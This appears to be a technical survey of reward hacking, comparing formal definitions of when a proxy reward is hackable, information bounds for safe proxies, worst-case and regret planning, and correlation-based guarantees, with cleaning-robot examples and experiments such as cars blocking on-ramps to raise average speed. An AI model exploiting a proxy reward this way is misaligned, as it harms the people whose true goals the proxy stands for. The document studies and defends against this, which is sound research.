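If the cleaning robot starts by cleaning each room half the time and training follows the steepest path under the room count, all three cleaning probabilities rise together until the robot always cleans every room. The true return rises throughout under both A and B, even though the room count is hackable against both.

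The rate varies with the environment and the rewards. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who constructed proxies by hand for several environments and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. To predict how often a particular designer will encounter reward hacking, we would need probabilities for her proxies and a model of training, as well as a prior on true rewards.

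### How much information a safe proxy needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* models both the true reward and the environment as random. Rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how it came about, and the true reward lies between −1 and 1. The designer fixes a proxy before the system learns about its environment. The system then learns the environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper studies that policy's expected true reward, averaged over true rewards and environments.

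Two baselines show how good or bad this result is. The first, which the paper calls the contemporary value, V₀, is the value of the best policy one could choose knowing nothing about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.

The second baseline, the primordial value, is what a fully capable system achieves if it optimises the best reward function that carries no information about the true reward or the environment. For example, a highly capable robot that maximised the output of a random network applied to its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. In the cases the paper covers, this value is close to zero and far below V₀. Let b be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in this case. The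 designer sets a safety threshold V† between b and V₀, and performance below it counts as catastrophic.

The main theorem gives the minimum amount of information that a proxy must carry to keep the expected true reward at or above V†. If I is the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward, measured in bits, then

I ≥ (1/a) [V† log₂(V†/b) + (1−V†) log₂((1−V†)/(1−b))].

If the system constructs the proxy from a fixed-length message that the designer sends, the message must be at least I bits long. The number a measures how attainable outcomes are. In each environment, there is a highest probability with which any policy can bring about a given outcome. Averaging this probability over environments gives one value for each outcome, and a is the largest of these values.

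Suppose a is 10⁻⁶, V† is 0.5 and b is 0.01. The expression in square brackets is 0.5 log₂ 50 + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. Dividing by a gives about 2.3 million bits.

A simplified version shows why attainability matters so much. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe and the rest are unsafe. The environment divides the outcomes at random into a million groups, and only one group turns out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so her proxy has to work for all of them. For the top-ranked outcome in a group to be safe half the time, instead of 1% of the time, the proxy needs at least 2.33 bits of information about that group. The rewards in different groups are independent, so the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits in total, nearly all of them about outcomes that turn out to be unattainable.

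The 2.3 million bits required would fit in a file of about 290 kilobytes. But a person who chooses between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so a designer who relied on such comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them. The paper's example is a coding agent whose outcomes are complete records of future prompts, data and logs. It suggests that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. For small b, however, the expression in brackets is roughly V† log₂(1/b). With a threshold of 0.5, it reaches one terabyte only if b is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The terabyte figure is only an illustration, and whether the requirement is prohibitive depends on how rare safe outcomes are.

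The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about an almost identical one. The paper relaxes this assumption by dividing outcomes into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The same bound holds, except that *a* now measures how attainable a cell is.

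How much this helps depends on whether similar outcomes are attainable together. Suppose the environment is deterministic and each cell contains a thousand outcomes, each attainable with probability 10⁻⁶. If these chances are independent, some outcome in the cell is attainable with probability about 10⁻³, and the bound falls to about 2,300 bits. If the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, a stays at 10⁻⁶ and the bound remains at 2.3 million bits. According to the paper, it is natural to expect something close to the second case, so generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem.

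The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes and probabilities the environment makes attainable. Then replacing a proxy with the mean true reward given that proxy never lowers the expected result. But even this mean reward can lead to catastrophe if the proxy carries too little information.

This is consistent with the fact that maximising the mean reward maximises expected return, because the system in the model learns the environment without updating its view of the true reward. If it maximised the mean reward given both the proxy and the environment, its expected result would be at least V₀, because it could still choose any uninformed policy. The danger in the model therefore comes from fixing the proxy in advance. The paper suggests continual updating as a possible remedy, in which the system asks the designer questions and learns from the environment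 what she wants.

Its other remedy is to limit optimisation. Suppose there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and the system starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies. It then shifts probability towards policies with high expected proxy reward, subject to a penalty for moving away from its starting distribution. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by exp(λJ), where J is the policy's expected proxy reward and λ is the optimisation pressure, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

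The paper proves that a proxy can be useful in this setting however little information it carries. For any positive limit on the number of bits, there is a proxy within the limit and a positive λ for which the expected true reward is above V₀. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies have some chance of differing in true value. The proof uses the proxy ηR + noise, where η is a small positive number and the noise is independent of the true reward R. At λ = 0, the expected true reward rises with λ at a rate equal to η times the expected variance in true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough amount of optimisation helps.

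The noise makes such a proxy almost certain to be hackable on a broad class, but optimising it slightly still helps on average. The theorem guarantees only that some level of optimisation pressure gives this benefit. The gain may be tiny, and the designer would need to know something about the true reward to tell when more optimisation will start to do harm.

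## Counting only changes that harm every admissible reward

The common-harm definition needs no probabilities. A step counts as hacking only if it raises the return under the proxy and lowers it under every admissible reward. On a broad class of policies, a non-trivial proxy avoids hacking under the existential definition only if it ranks policies as the admissible rewards do, unless one of those rewards is trivial. The common-harm definition also allows a proxy to rank policies by any weighted sum of the admissible rewards, so the pairwise impossibility does not apply to it.

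### Which proxies pass

Suppose T contains finitely many rewards R₁, …, Rₘ and the class of policies is broad. A proxy P passes the common-harm definition exactly when at least one of two conditions holds:

- **Weighted sum:** P ranks policies as y₁R₁ + … + yₘRₘ does, for some weights that are not negative.
- **Cancellation:** some non-negative weights, not all zero, make y₁R₁ + … + yₘRₘ trivial.

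The proof uses Gordan's theorem, a nineteenth-century result about linear inequalities. For any finite list of vectors a₁, …, aₖ, exactly one of these statements is true:

- Some direction d satisfies aⱼ·d < 0 for every j.
- Some non-negative weights, not all zero, satisfy y₁a₁ + … + yₖaₖ = 0.

The two statements can't both be true, because the inner product of the weighted sum with d would then be both zero and negative. At least one must be true, depending on whether the set of all weighted averages of the vectors contains the origin. If it does, the second statement holds. If it doesn't, let c be the point of the set nearest the origin. Then c·aⱼ is at least |c|² for every j, since otherwise a small move from c towards aⱼ would lead closer to the origin. So d = −c satisfies the first statement.

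Now apply the theorem to the vectors −p, r₁, …, rₘ, where p and rᵢ are the projections of P and Rᵢ as before. A broad class contains short steps in every direction, so P fails exactly when some d satisfies p·d > 0 and rᵢ·d < 0 for every i. By Gordan's theorem, P passes exactly when there are non-negative weights, not all zero, with

y₁r₁ + … + yₘrₘ = y₀p.

If y₀ is positive, dividing the equation by y₀ gives the weighted-sum condition. If y₀ is zero, the equation is the cancellation condition. Conversely, either condition supplies weights that solve the equation.

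For the cleaning robot with A = [1,1.5,2] and B = [1,1.5,3], every weighted sum is a multiple of [1,1.5,k] for some k between 2 and 3. The proxy [1,1.5,2.5] passes because it is the equally weighted average of A and B. The room count [1,1,1] fails because in every weighted sum the bedroom is worth 1.5 times as much as the attic.

The proof also shows how to find a harmful step. For the vectors −[1,1,1], A and B, the point nearest the origin is a positive multiple of [−17,−2,13]. Reversing and rescaling it gives a step that cleans the attic 0.17 more, the bedroom 0.02 more and the kitchen 0.13 less. The step raises the room count by 0.06 and lowers the return by 0.06 under A and 0.19 under B.

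A proxy can also fail because its values fall outside the range the designer considers possible. If it values the kitchen at 3.5, cleaning the kitchen 0.2 more and the attic 0.65 less raises the proxy return by 0.05 but lowers the return by 0.25 under A and by 0.05 under B.

### How much the definition allows

With A and B, the existential definition accepts two non-trivial rankings, while the common-harm definition accepts one for every k from 2 to 3. When the admissible rewards are more varied, a proxy can pass even if every value in it is somewhat wrong. Suppose the designer knows that one of three rooms is worth 2 and the others 1 each, but not which room is worth 2. The admissible rewards are then [2,1,1], [1,2,1] and [1,1,2]. If a proxy's room values add up to 4s, we can write it as a weighted sum of these rewards, where the weight on each reward is the proxy's value for the room worth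 2 under that reward, minus s. A non-trivial proxy passes exactly when none of these weights is negative, which means that it gives each room at least a quarter of the total.

The room count passes this test, and so do all proxies close enough to it, including [1,1,1.9]. Under this definition, unlike the pairwise one, the designer can misjudge a value slightly without making the proxy fail.

If the cancellation condition holds, every proxy passes. The condition holds if T contains a trivial reward, or a reward and its negative, but it can also hold without either. For example, [2,−1,−1], [−1,2,−1] and [−1,−1,2] each describe an owner who wants one room cleaned and the other two left alone. These rewards add up to zero, so no step lowers all three returns, and every proxy passes, even one that penalises all cleaning.

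Gordan's theorem, applied to the admissible rewards alone, shows that cancellation is impossible exactly when some step lowers every return. The designer can therefore rule out cancellation by naming one change that would be bad whichever reward is true. If every room certainly has positive value, cleaning every room less is such a change.

When such a step e exists, we can also count approved steps that lower some returns and raise none as hacking, and the same proxies still pass. If d is one of these approved steps, adding a small enough multiple of e to it gives a step that lowers every return but still raises the proxy return, so the proxy already fails the original definition.

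### Finite sets of policies and infinite sets of rewards

On a finite set of policies, every weighted sum still passes, but other proxies may pass too. Consider four policies with these returns:

| Policy | Proxy | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| X | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 11 |

No step that raises the proxy return lowers the returns under both R₁ and R₂, so the proxy passes. But it is hackable against every weighted sum of R₁ and R₂ whose weights are not both zero. Such a sum avoids ranking U above V only if the weight on R₁ is at least three times the weight on R₂, and it avoids ranking X above Y only if the weight on R₂ is at least three times the weight on R₁.

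The proxy fails once the system can toss a coin at the start to decide which of two policies to follow. A coin toss between U and X gives an average proxy return of 1 and an average return of 5 under either true reward. A coin toss between V and Y raises the average proxy return to 2 but lowers both average true returns to 4. The coin toss averages the policies' visit counts, not their action probabilities.

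The characterisation can also fail if T is infinite. Suppose each item that a robot collects adds 1 to the return and each lava square it crosses subtracts k, where k could be any positive whole number. A proxy that only penalises lava passes, because every change that raises the proxy's return reduces lava crossings and therefore raises the true return for large enough k. But every weighted sum of the rewards in T gives the items some value, so none is equivalent to this proxy. The characterisation does hold if the projections of the rewards in T form a closed and bounded set, because their weighted averages then include the nearest point that the proof of Gordan's theorem requires.

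### Harsanyi's theorem on combining utilities

In a different setting, the economist John Harsanyi showed in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that a few conditions on preferences are enough to make social welfare a weighted sum of people's utilities. Critics had rejected the older idea that social welfare is the sum of people's utilities because it relied on intuition to measure and compare those utilities. Abram Bergson had proposed a more general social welfare function, whose form each person could choose according to their own values.

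The theorem, as Mongin (1994) states it, assumes that each individual, and an observer who judges for society, ranks lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) by the expected value of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. If the observer is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, then the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant.

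Here the admissible rewards replace Harsanyi's individuals, and the proxy replaces his observer. Policies correspond to lotteries, because return is linear in visit counts just as expected utility is linear in probabilities. Harsanyi's indifference condition requires p·d to be zero whenever a step d leaves the return unchanged under every admissible reward. By linear algebra, this holds on a broad class exactly when p is a weighted sum of the rᵢ.

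The room count violates this condition. Cleaning the attic 0.6 more and the bedroom 0.4 less leaves the returns under A and B unchanged but raises the room count by 0.2. If the robot also cleans the kitchen slightly less, both true returns fall and the room count still rises.

The indifference condition alone allows negative weights. For example, the proxy [1,1.5,1] satisfies it because the proxy equals 2A − B. But cleaning the attic 0.3 more and the kitchen 0.2 less raises the proxy's return by 0.1 and lowers the return by 0.1 under A and 0.3 under B. The common-harm definition excludes this proxy because it also considers steps that make every reward worse. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Harsanyi's 1955 proof used the indifference version of the Pareto condition. His theorem therefore gives the weighted sum, and Gordan's theorem adds the non-negative weights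 and the exception for rewards that cancel.

The ethical interpretation is harder to apply to admissible rewards, because only one of them is true. If the return under that reward falls, a gain under the others benefits nobody. In Harsanyi's setting, every individual exists, so a gain to one person is a real benefit to weigh against another's loss.

### Incomplete preferences

Standard expected utility theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that a person can compare any two options. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory without this assumption. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) report that he found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning that he doubted that even an ideally rational person must have complete preferences.

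A utility function in Aumann's sense gives x a higher utility than y whenever a person prefers x to y, but x can also have the higher utility when she is unable to compare the two. If cancellation is impossible, the non-trivial proxies that pass the common-harm definition are the linear utilities of this kind for the ranking on which the admissible rewards agree. Such a proxy gives one policy a higher return than another whenever every admissible reward does. When the admissible rewards disagree, the proxy still ranks the two policies, but the designer's knowledge doesn't support that ranking.

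Aumann's theory therefore corresponds to choosing one complete ranking that respects an incomplete one. Aumann (1964) reported in a correction that one of the original theorems was false as stated. It is true if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, as they do here when T is finite, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, study preferences over lotteries on a compact set of prizes, such as any finite set. They prove that if the preferences satisfy the standard axioms except completeness, some set of utility functions represents them by unanimity, in the sense described earlier. The result supports using an admissible set, because a set of rewards can exactly describe the judgements of a designer who obeys these axioms but can't rank every pair of policies.

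More than one set of rewards can describe the same judgements. For example, adding the average of A and B to T doesn't change which policies all the rewards agree on. It doesn't affect the common-harm definition either, since a step that lowers the returns under A and B also lowers their average. But the existential definition accepts [1,1.5,2.5] only after the average is added.

On a broad class, a proxy passes the common-harm definition for a finite set T exactly when it passes the existential definition for the set of all weighted averages of T. If the designer knows only comparisons, this is a reason to prefer the common-harm definition, because its result doesn't depend on which of several equally accurate sets she writes down.

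### Harm to the true reward

A proxy can pass and still cause great harm under the true reward. Suppose cleaning the attic is worth 1 and cleaning the bedroom is worth 1. Cleaning the kitchen is worth 10 if the owner wants it cleaned, but −10 if she has left fragile work there. The admissible rewards are then [1,1,10] and [1,1,−10], and any proxy [1,1,k] with k between −10 and 10 passes.

If the designer chooses the proxy [1,1,10], a robot that maximises it cleans the whole house. If the kitchen contains fragile work, the robot's true return is −8, compared with 2 for cleaning only the attic and bedroom and 0 for doing nothing. The definition doesn't count the switch to cleaning the kitchen as hacking, because it would improve the return under the other reward. It treats [1,1,10] and the cautious proxy [1,1,0] alike, even though a robot that maximises [1,1,0] gains nothing by cleaning the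 kitchen.

If a proxy passes and its return rises at every step of training, the last policy has at least as high a return as the first under at least one admissible reward. If a non-trivial proxy passes, no policy has a higher return under every admissible reward than a policy that maximises the proxy. If all the weights are positive, the maximising policy is also Pareto optimal. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) presents an algorithm that efficiently finds Pareto-optimal stochastic policies for several rewards, for example when a robot has to balance its task reward against how often it needs a reset. But a Pareto-optimal policy can still be bad under the true reward, like the policy that cleans the fragile kitchen.

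One defence of the definition is that the weights can express the designer's probabilities. If they do, the proxy is the mean reward, and she has accepted a possible loss in exchange for a higher expected return. Suppose the weights add up to 1 and the returns under each reward vary by at most G across policies. No approved step can then lower the return under reward Rⱼ by as much as

G(1−yⱼ)/yⱼ.

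If Rⱼ has a weight of 0.9, this limit is G/9. If its weight is 0.5, the limit is G, which is no tighter than the limit already set by the reward's range.

However, the definition doesn't require the weights to match anyone's beliefs. Even if the designer were 99% sure that the kitchen contains fragile work, [1,1,10] would still pass. Like the mean reward, the weights also depend on the scale of the admissible rewards, so the designer can interpret them as probabilities only after putting the rewards on a common scale.

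### Learning the weights from comparisons

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) study whether comparisons can reveal several rewards at once. An expert compares two sequences of states and actions, and can prefer either one, call them equally good or call them incomparable. In driving, for example, one sequence might be faster and the other safer. Most existing methods discard comparisons that the expert can't decide, but Drago and colleagues treat them as evidence of a conflict between objectives.

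The model gives each sequence a separate utility for each objective. When the expert compares two sequences, the score for a preference depends on the utility differences summed across objectives, and the score for "incomparable" depends on how widely those differences vary. If the model is correct and the comparisons are varied enough, the answers identify the sum of the utilities but don't fully identify the separate objectives. With two objectives, the comparisons don't determine which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many rotations of the objectives generally fit the data equally well.

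This gives the equal-weight sum an advantage over other proxies. The designer can learn it without knowing the separate objectives, and it passes the common-harm definition for those objectives on a broad class. Other weights can be unsafe because they apply to the learned objectives, which may be rotated versions of the real ones. With three objectives, one rotation that fits the data turns weights of 1, 0 and 0 on the learned objectives into −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 on the real ones, so the proxy penalises an objective that the expert values.

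Weights closer to equal avoid this problem. With three objectives, the designer can safely put a weight of up to 2/3 on one learned objective and split the rest equally between the other two, provided the expert is no more sensitive to conflict than modeled.

These results are less useful to a designer who is unsure which single reward is true. The weights are equal because the model gives an objective with more influence on the expert's preferences larger differences in utility, so the weights don't measure how likely each objective is to be the true reward. Drago and colleagues study only conflicts between objectives, which they distinguish from incomparability caused by missing information or an ambiguous question. In their setting, all the objectives matter to the expert at once, as all the individuals do in Harsanyi's.

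### A minimum standard

The common-harm definition is easier to defend as a minimum standard that every proxy should meet. A proxy fails if some step raises its return but does harm whichever admissible reward is true. The designer can reject such a proxy without assigning probabilities to the rewards or putting them on a common scale, and nobody can defend the step as a gamble that might turn out well.

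When T is finite, the designer can check the standard by using linear programming to search for non-negative weights that meet either of the two conditions. If no such weights exist, a second linear program finds a harmful step. For the room count, that step is to clean the attic more and the kitchen less. The designer can then correct the relative values of the rooms without knowing exactly what the kitchen is worth. A proxy that passes needs a further test of how much it could lose under each admissible reward, because [1,1,10] and [1,1,0] both pass in the example with the fragile kitchen.

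## Worst-case returns and comparison with a reference policy

In the example with the fragile kitchen, a robot that cleans the whole house has a true return of either 12 or −8, while one that cleans only the attic and bedroom has a return of 2 either way. The worst-case return W is the lower figure for each policy, so it is −8 for the first and 2 for the second. A cautious designer could use the worst-case-return definition, which requires that raising the proxy return never lowers W. Few proxies meet this requirement when the robot can act at random. If the designer only wants the trained policy to be at least as good as one she already trusts, she can get a guarantee that covers a large admissible set.

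### Which proxies pass

W is the minimum of several linear functions of the visit counts, so it is concave and piecewise linear. Each linear piece covers a region of visit counts where one admissible reward gives the lowest return. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues is about two linear returns, so it applies to the proxy and W within each region, but not directly across regions.

We call an admissible reward binding if it gives the lowest return throughout some open region of visit counts. If T is finite and the system can use any policy, a non-trivial proxy P passes the worst-case-return definition exactly when every binding reward is trivial or equivalent to P. This follows from Theorem 1.

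Suppose first that P passes, and let R be a binding reward. In R's region, W equals the return under R, and the region contains short steps in every direction. None of these steps can raise the return under P and lower it under R, so by the proof of Theorem 1, R is either trivial or equivalent to P.

Now suppose every binding reward is trivial or equivalent to P. Each one's projection is zero or a positive multiple of p, so its return has the form a(P·f) + b, with constants a ≥ 0 and b. The regions of the binding rewards, with their boundaries, cover all the visit counts, so W(f) is the smallest of finitely many expressions of this form. None of them falls when P·f rises, so W doesn't fall either.

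For example, suppose the owner cares about only one of two rooms, but the designer doesn't know which. If the robot cleans the rooms with probabilities x and y, the worst-case return is min(x, y). Both rewards are binding and the two are not equivalent, so only trivial proxies pass. The proxy x + y fails when the robot moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.1), because the proxy return rises from 1 to 1.1 while the worst-case return falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

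In this example, no reward function ranks policies as W does. Cleaning only the first room and cleaning only the second both have a worst-case return of 0. If a reward function gives these two policies the same return, it also gives that return to a policy that chooses between them by coin toss, because return is linear in visit counts. But the coin-toss policy has a worst-case return of 0.5, so W ranks it higher.

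A proxy can also pass without being equivalent to W, which could not happen if W were an ordinary non-trivial return. In the two-state environment, suppose the true reward is either the proxy, with rewards 0, 3, 2 and 1.2, or a constant reward of 1. The constant reward gives every policy a return of 2, so W(f) is the smaller of P·f and 2. The four deterministic policies have proxy returns of 1, 1.2, 3.3 and 5 and worst-case returns of 1, 1.2, 2 and 2. Raising the proxy return never lowers W, even among randomized policies, but the last two deterministic policies have the same W and different proxy returns.

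### The zero point of each reward

As in inverse reward design, the worst case depends on the zero point of each reward. For A = [1,1.5,2] and B = [1,1.5,3], the worst-case return always equals the return under A, so the proxy A passes.

Now suppose that, if B is true, the owner also loses 0.5 whatever the robot does. The return under B is then lower than under A if the robot cleans the kitchen with probability below 0.5, and higher if the probability is above 0.5. Both rewards are binding, so no non-trivial proxy passes. If the fixed loss is 1 or more, B always gives the lowest return, up to ties, so the proxy B passes and A fails. Potential shaping has the same effect as a fixed loss, because it can lower every return by the same amount.

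The result also depends on which policies are considered. If the fixed cost is 0.5 and every policy has the robot clean the kitchen more than half the time, A gives the lowest return for every policy, so the proxy A passes on this smaller class. The universal definition, in contrast, gives the same result on every broad class.

One way to remove the dependence on the zero point is to measure regret, as in the no-free-lunch theorem. Regret is how far a policy's return falls short of the best policy's, so adding a constant to all returns doesn't change it. The designer then looks for the policy whose largest regret over the admissible rewards is smallest.

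Minimizing the maximum regret can produce a less cautious policy than maximizing the worst-case return. In the example with the fragile kitchen, the policy with the best worst-case return cleans only the attic and bedroom, and its regret is 10 if the owner wanted the kitchen cleaned. A robot that cleans the kitchen half the time has a regret of 5 under either reward, which is the lowest maximum regret any policy can achieve, but its return is −3 if the kitchen contains fragile work. A missed gain of 10 adds as much to regret as a loss of 10. A designer who worries mainly about damage would therefore prefer to use the worst-case return, with the return for doing nothing set to zero.

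### Planning for an uncertain reward

If T is finite, a linear program can find the policy with the highest worst-case return. It maximises a number t over all achievable visit counts f, subject to R·f ≥ t for every R in T. This calculation doesn't require a proxy, and often optimising a proxy could not replace it. Suppose the robot in the two-room example has time for only one room. The coin toss then has the highest worst-case return, 0.5. Any reward that makes the coin toss optimal also makes it optimal to always clean the same room, which has a worst-case return of 0.

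Minimising the largest regret is harder when T is infinite. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* studies Markov decision processes that have a bounded polytope of feasible rewards instead of a single reward function. The regret of a policy f is the largest value of R·g − R·f over all feasible rewards R and all rival policies g. Both R and g vary, so their product is no longer linear. Finding the policy with the smallest regret is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently.

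Only some rival policies matter. The paper calls a policy nondominated if it is optimal for some feasible reward, and the largest regret always involves such a policy. The algorithm finds all of them by exploring the polytope of rewards:

1. Pick any feasible reward and compute an optimal policy for it.
2. Write down the linear inequalities that describe all the rewards for which this policy stays optimal. They define a region of the polytope.
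3. For each face of the region, use a linear program to look for a feasible reward just beyond it, and compute an optimal policy for that reward.
4. Repeat with each new policy until no new ones appear.

The running time grows linearly with the number of nondominated policies, which can be very large. The paper reports speeding up an earlier method by orders of magnitude.

### A reference policy and a correlated proxy

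A designer often has a reference policy, such as an existing controller or ordinary human driving, that she could use instead of the newly trained one. She may only need to know that training won't leave her worse off. If, for each possible reward, we subtract the reference policy's return from the new policy's return, any constant added to both returns cancels.

Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this comparison. Multiplying all visit counts by 1−γ turns them into visit frequencies, which add up to 1. If returns are multiplied by the same factor, the reference policy's return is the average of the reward over that policy's visit frequencies, ν. The proxy and the true reward are each standardised by subtracting their own average over ν and dividing by their own standard deviation over ν. The correlation r is the average over ν of the product of the two standardised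 rewards.

They require r to be positive and count it as hacking if optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the reference policy. In their traffic simulation, for example, self-driving cars can raise the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, which lets motorway traffic flow freely but means the cars on the ramps never get through.

This definition ignores most of the steps from one policy to another that the pairwise definition considers. If every room has positive value, a robot that maximises the room count cleans the whole house, and no reference policy can do better. The room count is therefore never hackable under this definition, although under the pairwise definition it is hackable against both A and B when the robot can act at random.

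The correlation also limits the harm that a policy can do while it stays close to the reference policy. Let μ be the visit frequencies of the new policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the sum, over all states and actions, of (μ−ν)²/ν. Let x be the increase in the standardised proxy return over the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the standardised true return rises by at least

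(x − √((1−r²)χ²)) / r.

The bound applies only if every action the new policy takes in a state is one the reference policy sometimes takes there. The paper's training method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximises the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to √χ², with the size of the penalty taken from this bound. The reference policy has a bound of zero, so the policy with the highest bound can't be worse than the reference under any true reward with correlation r.

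### The worst correlated reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* calculates the exact worst-case return. Its admissible set contains every reward that has correlation r with the proxy and a fixed average and standard deviation over ν. The values chosen for the average and standard deviation only shift and scale the returns, so they don't affect which policy has the highest worst-case return.

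The paper solves for the worst reward with Lagrange multipliers, but a geometric argument gives the same answer. Treat rewards as vectors, with the average of their product over ν as the inner product. The standardised proxy P and the standardised true reward R both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is r. So we can write

R = rP + √(1−r²) u,

where u has length 1, is perpendicular to P and has an average of zero over ν.

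Let L = μ/ν, so that L is 2 where the new policy takes an action twice as often as the reference policy. The increase in the true return is the inner product of R with L−1. The vector L−1 has squared length χ² and a component x along P, so the rest of it has length √(χ²−x²). The true return rises least when u points directly against this remainder, and the smallest increase is

rx − √(1−r²) √(χ²−x²).

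The paper trains a policy to maximise this quantity. Although the set of rewards is not convex, a local minimum found with Lagrange multipliers is also the global minimum, because the possible vectors u form a sphere and a linear function on a sphere has no other local minimum.

Suppose a robot can choose any of four activities at every step, and the reference policy chooses each a quarter of the time. The correlation r is 0.8. The next table shows the worst true reward for three new policies, which is the same for all three.

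| Activity | Proxy reward | Worst true reward | Reference | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dusting | 1 | −0.05 | 25% | 67.7% | 68.1% | 35.5% |
| Sweeping | 1 | 1.65 | 25% | 17.3% | 6.9% | 27.5% |
| Idling | −1 | −0.8 | 25% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 18.5% |
| Charging | −1 | −0.8 | 25% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 18.5% |

The proxy reward is the same for dusting and sweeping. Each new policy increases dusting more than sweeping, so in the worst case dusting is nearly worthless and sweeping is worth much more than its proxy value. The correlation requirement limits how far the true values can differ from the proxy values. It applies to the rewards for all activities together, so they can't all be as low as possible at once.

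| Policy | Increase in proxy return | χ² | Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | Exact smallest increase in true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.132 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.125 | −0.120 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.112 | 0.140 |

Policies 1 and 2 are equally far from the reference policy, but only policy 1 raises the proxy return enough to guarantee an improvement. Both formulas become positive when x exceeds √((1−r²)χ²), which is 0.6 for these two policies. For a fixed χ², the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues is the tangent to the exact curve at this threshold, so both formulas guarantee an improvement for the same policies. However, they can rank policies differently. Policy 1 scores highest under the tangent, while policy 3, which makes a smaller change but mostly in the direction of the proxy, scores highest under the exact formula.

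### Why one guarantee can cover every admissible reward

The rewards in this admissible set can rank policies in many different ways, so no non-trivial proxy satisfies the universal definition on a broad class of policies. Yet policy 1 is better than the reference policy under every reward in the set. This is possible because the universal definition covers every switch from one policy to another, while the comparison with the reference policy covers only switches away from that policy.

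Let θ be the angle whose cosine is r. The admissible rewards point in directions at an angle θ from the proxy. A step is safe under all of them if its angle to the proxy is at most 90° − θ, so the safe steps form a cone around the proxy. The universal definition requires every step that raises the proxy return to be safe. These steps cover all angles below 90°, so they fit inside the cone only if θ is zero. The guarantee for a reference policy covers only steps that start from that policy and lie inside the cone. For r = 0.8, θ is about 37° and the cone extends to about 53° from the proxy, so it includes policy 1, at about 46°, but not policy 2, at 60°.

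There may be no achievable step inside the cone. This can happen when part of the proxy varies in a way that no policy can exploit, for example because of potential shaping, so that every achievable step is at a large angle to the proxy. The best guaranteed improvement is then zero, which the designer gets by keeping the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can prevent a loss without ensuring any improvement.

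The guarantee also depends on the correlation r, which the designer can't measure without knowing the true reward. If r is 0.7 instead of 0.8, the smallest increase for policy 1 is 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02, so an improvement is no longer certain. For a policy that raises the proxy return, the smallest increase grows with r, so the guarantee still holds if the designer underestimates r but can fail if they overestimate it.

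### Actions the reference policy never takes

The correlation, average and standard deviation over ν don't depend on the rewards for actions that the reference policy never takes, so a true reward in the admissible set can be arbitrarily low for those actions. If the reference policy never enters lava, the set includes true rewards with every possible penalty for lava. The worst-case return of a new policy with any chance of entering lava then has no lower limit, so both bounds exclude such policies.

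Actions that the reference policy rarely takes are penalized almost as heavily. Suppose the reference policy takes an action in some state one time in 10,000, and the new policy takes it one time in 100. This change alone adds 0.98 to χ², nearly as much as policy 1's entire χ².

A deterministic reference policy leaves no room for improvement. If the new policy takes only actions that the reference policy takes, it makes the same choice in every state it reaches, so its visit counts are the same. To get a useful guarantee, the designer needs a reference policy that already varies its behaviour and includes the better behaviour.

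The approach helps when unfamiliar states are dangerous, since the robot avoids lava even though nobody mentioned it. But the robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, which is also a drawback of the risk-averse planning in inverse reward design.

### Experiments with the two methods

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method on a language model and in four simulations, which covered traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses for diabetes and a grid on which a robot waters tomatoes. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy omits the political damage from restrictions. In the diabetes simulation, it gives the cost of treatment more weight than the patient's health. The table shows the median true return over five training runs. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and insulin are in thousands.

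| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy with no penalty | χ² penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit frequencies | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

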